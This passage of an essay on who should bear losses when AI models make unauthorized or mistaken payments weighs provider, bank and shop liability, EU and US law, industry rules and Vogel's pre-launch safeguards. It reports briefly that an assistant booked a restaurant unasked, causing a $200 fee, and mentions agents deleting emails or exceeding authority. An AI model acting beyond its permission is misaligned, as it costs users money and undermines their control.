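The provider can also spread the cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 users each make 10 payments a month through their assistants, and one payment in 2,000 goes wrong at an average loss of €90. Without compensation, five users a month would lose an average of €90 each. Compensating them would cost the provider €450, or 45 cents for each of the 1,000 users.

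Liability would also change how the assistant behaves. As in the earlier example, a provider that ignores the part of a loss its users bear will let the assistant act on weaker evidence. If the provider had to bear the full loss, the assistant would ask Ana more questions but make fewer wrong payments.

The main objection to holding providers liable is that they can't easily disprove a false claim. Someone who regrets a purchase can say they never wanted it, and there is no request to show otherwise. Providers might respond by asking for approval of every payment or by refusing to handle payments. Limiting their liability to actions outside the user's recorded permission would reduce this problem.

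Some recent law supports holding the provider responsible. Vogel notes that companies in California can no longer avoid civil liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. A claimant must still show that the company is liable. Vogel also mentions a proposal by two US senators to extend the anti-hacking law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage.

The EU's new product liability rules make manufacturers liable, without proof of fault, for some harm caused by defective products. The rules cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They cover the destruction of private data, so they might help someone whose assistant deleted their emails, but they don't cover purely financial losses like Ana's €94.

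### The case for making the bank or shop pay

The bank sees the payment just before the money leaves, and can delay transfers to new recipients or refuse an agent whose token doesn't permit the payment. If it ignores such a limit, or keeps accepting an agent after Ana has withdrawn access, it should bear the loss. So should a shop that can see that an agent has exceeded its authority.

Beyond that, the case for holding the bank responsible is weaker. The bank didn't choose the assistant and can't tell whether Ana disputed a bill by phone. If it had to pay for every mistake, it would have a strong reason to block all agents, including reliable ones.

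The Consumer Bankers Association would prefer the industry to write private network rules that bind developers, merchants and banks, as card networks do. It considers immediate changes to the law unlikely and perhaps unnecessary. FS Vector's *Agentic Payments* advertises a white paper, presented with Meta, that also favours an industry-led framework. Private rules could arrive sooner than legislation and handle technical details better. But banks and Meta, which makes Muse, have an interest in how such rules divide losses, and users may have little say in them. In June 2026, US congressman Bill Foster questioned whether the law was ready for cases where an agent's payment goes wrong, in remarks published in the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026).

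### Settling responsibility in advance

Vogel, who heads the AI governance organization EqualAI, argues that companies should settle permission and responsibility before an assistant acts. In one of her examples, the investor Jason Yeh reportedly asked Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table instead, and he had to pay a $200 cancellation fee he had never approved. Instinct was responding to a request, but nobody had asked it to book.

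She wants assistants to have only the access a task requires, with safeguards before they spend money or share sensitive data. Companies should decide before launch who investigates unauthorized actions, who can stop them and how users get compensation. Independent testers should check that assistants ask before acting and fully disconnect when users revoke access. Companies should also report and study failures.

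Her strongest evidence that this needs doing beforehand is how long problems stay hidden. A public record by the security firm Manifold lists 59 incidents since July 2025. The median incident took 70 days to discover, and security controls detected only 11 of the 59. Not all of these were payment errors, but 70 days is longer than the 60 days after which a US consumer's liability for further unauthorized transfers can become unlimited.

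Vogel's proposal would give Yeh someone to complain to, but it leaves open who must pay when the company and the user disagree. If companies alone decide how to compensate users, they can offer very little. The law could set a minimum by requiring the provider to refund any payment outside the user's recorded permission and to prove what that permission was. Ana would then not have to reconstruct what happened while she was asleep, because the provider already holds the permission ledger and the activity record.
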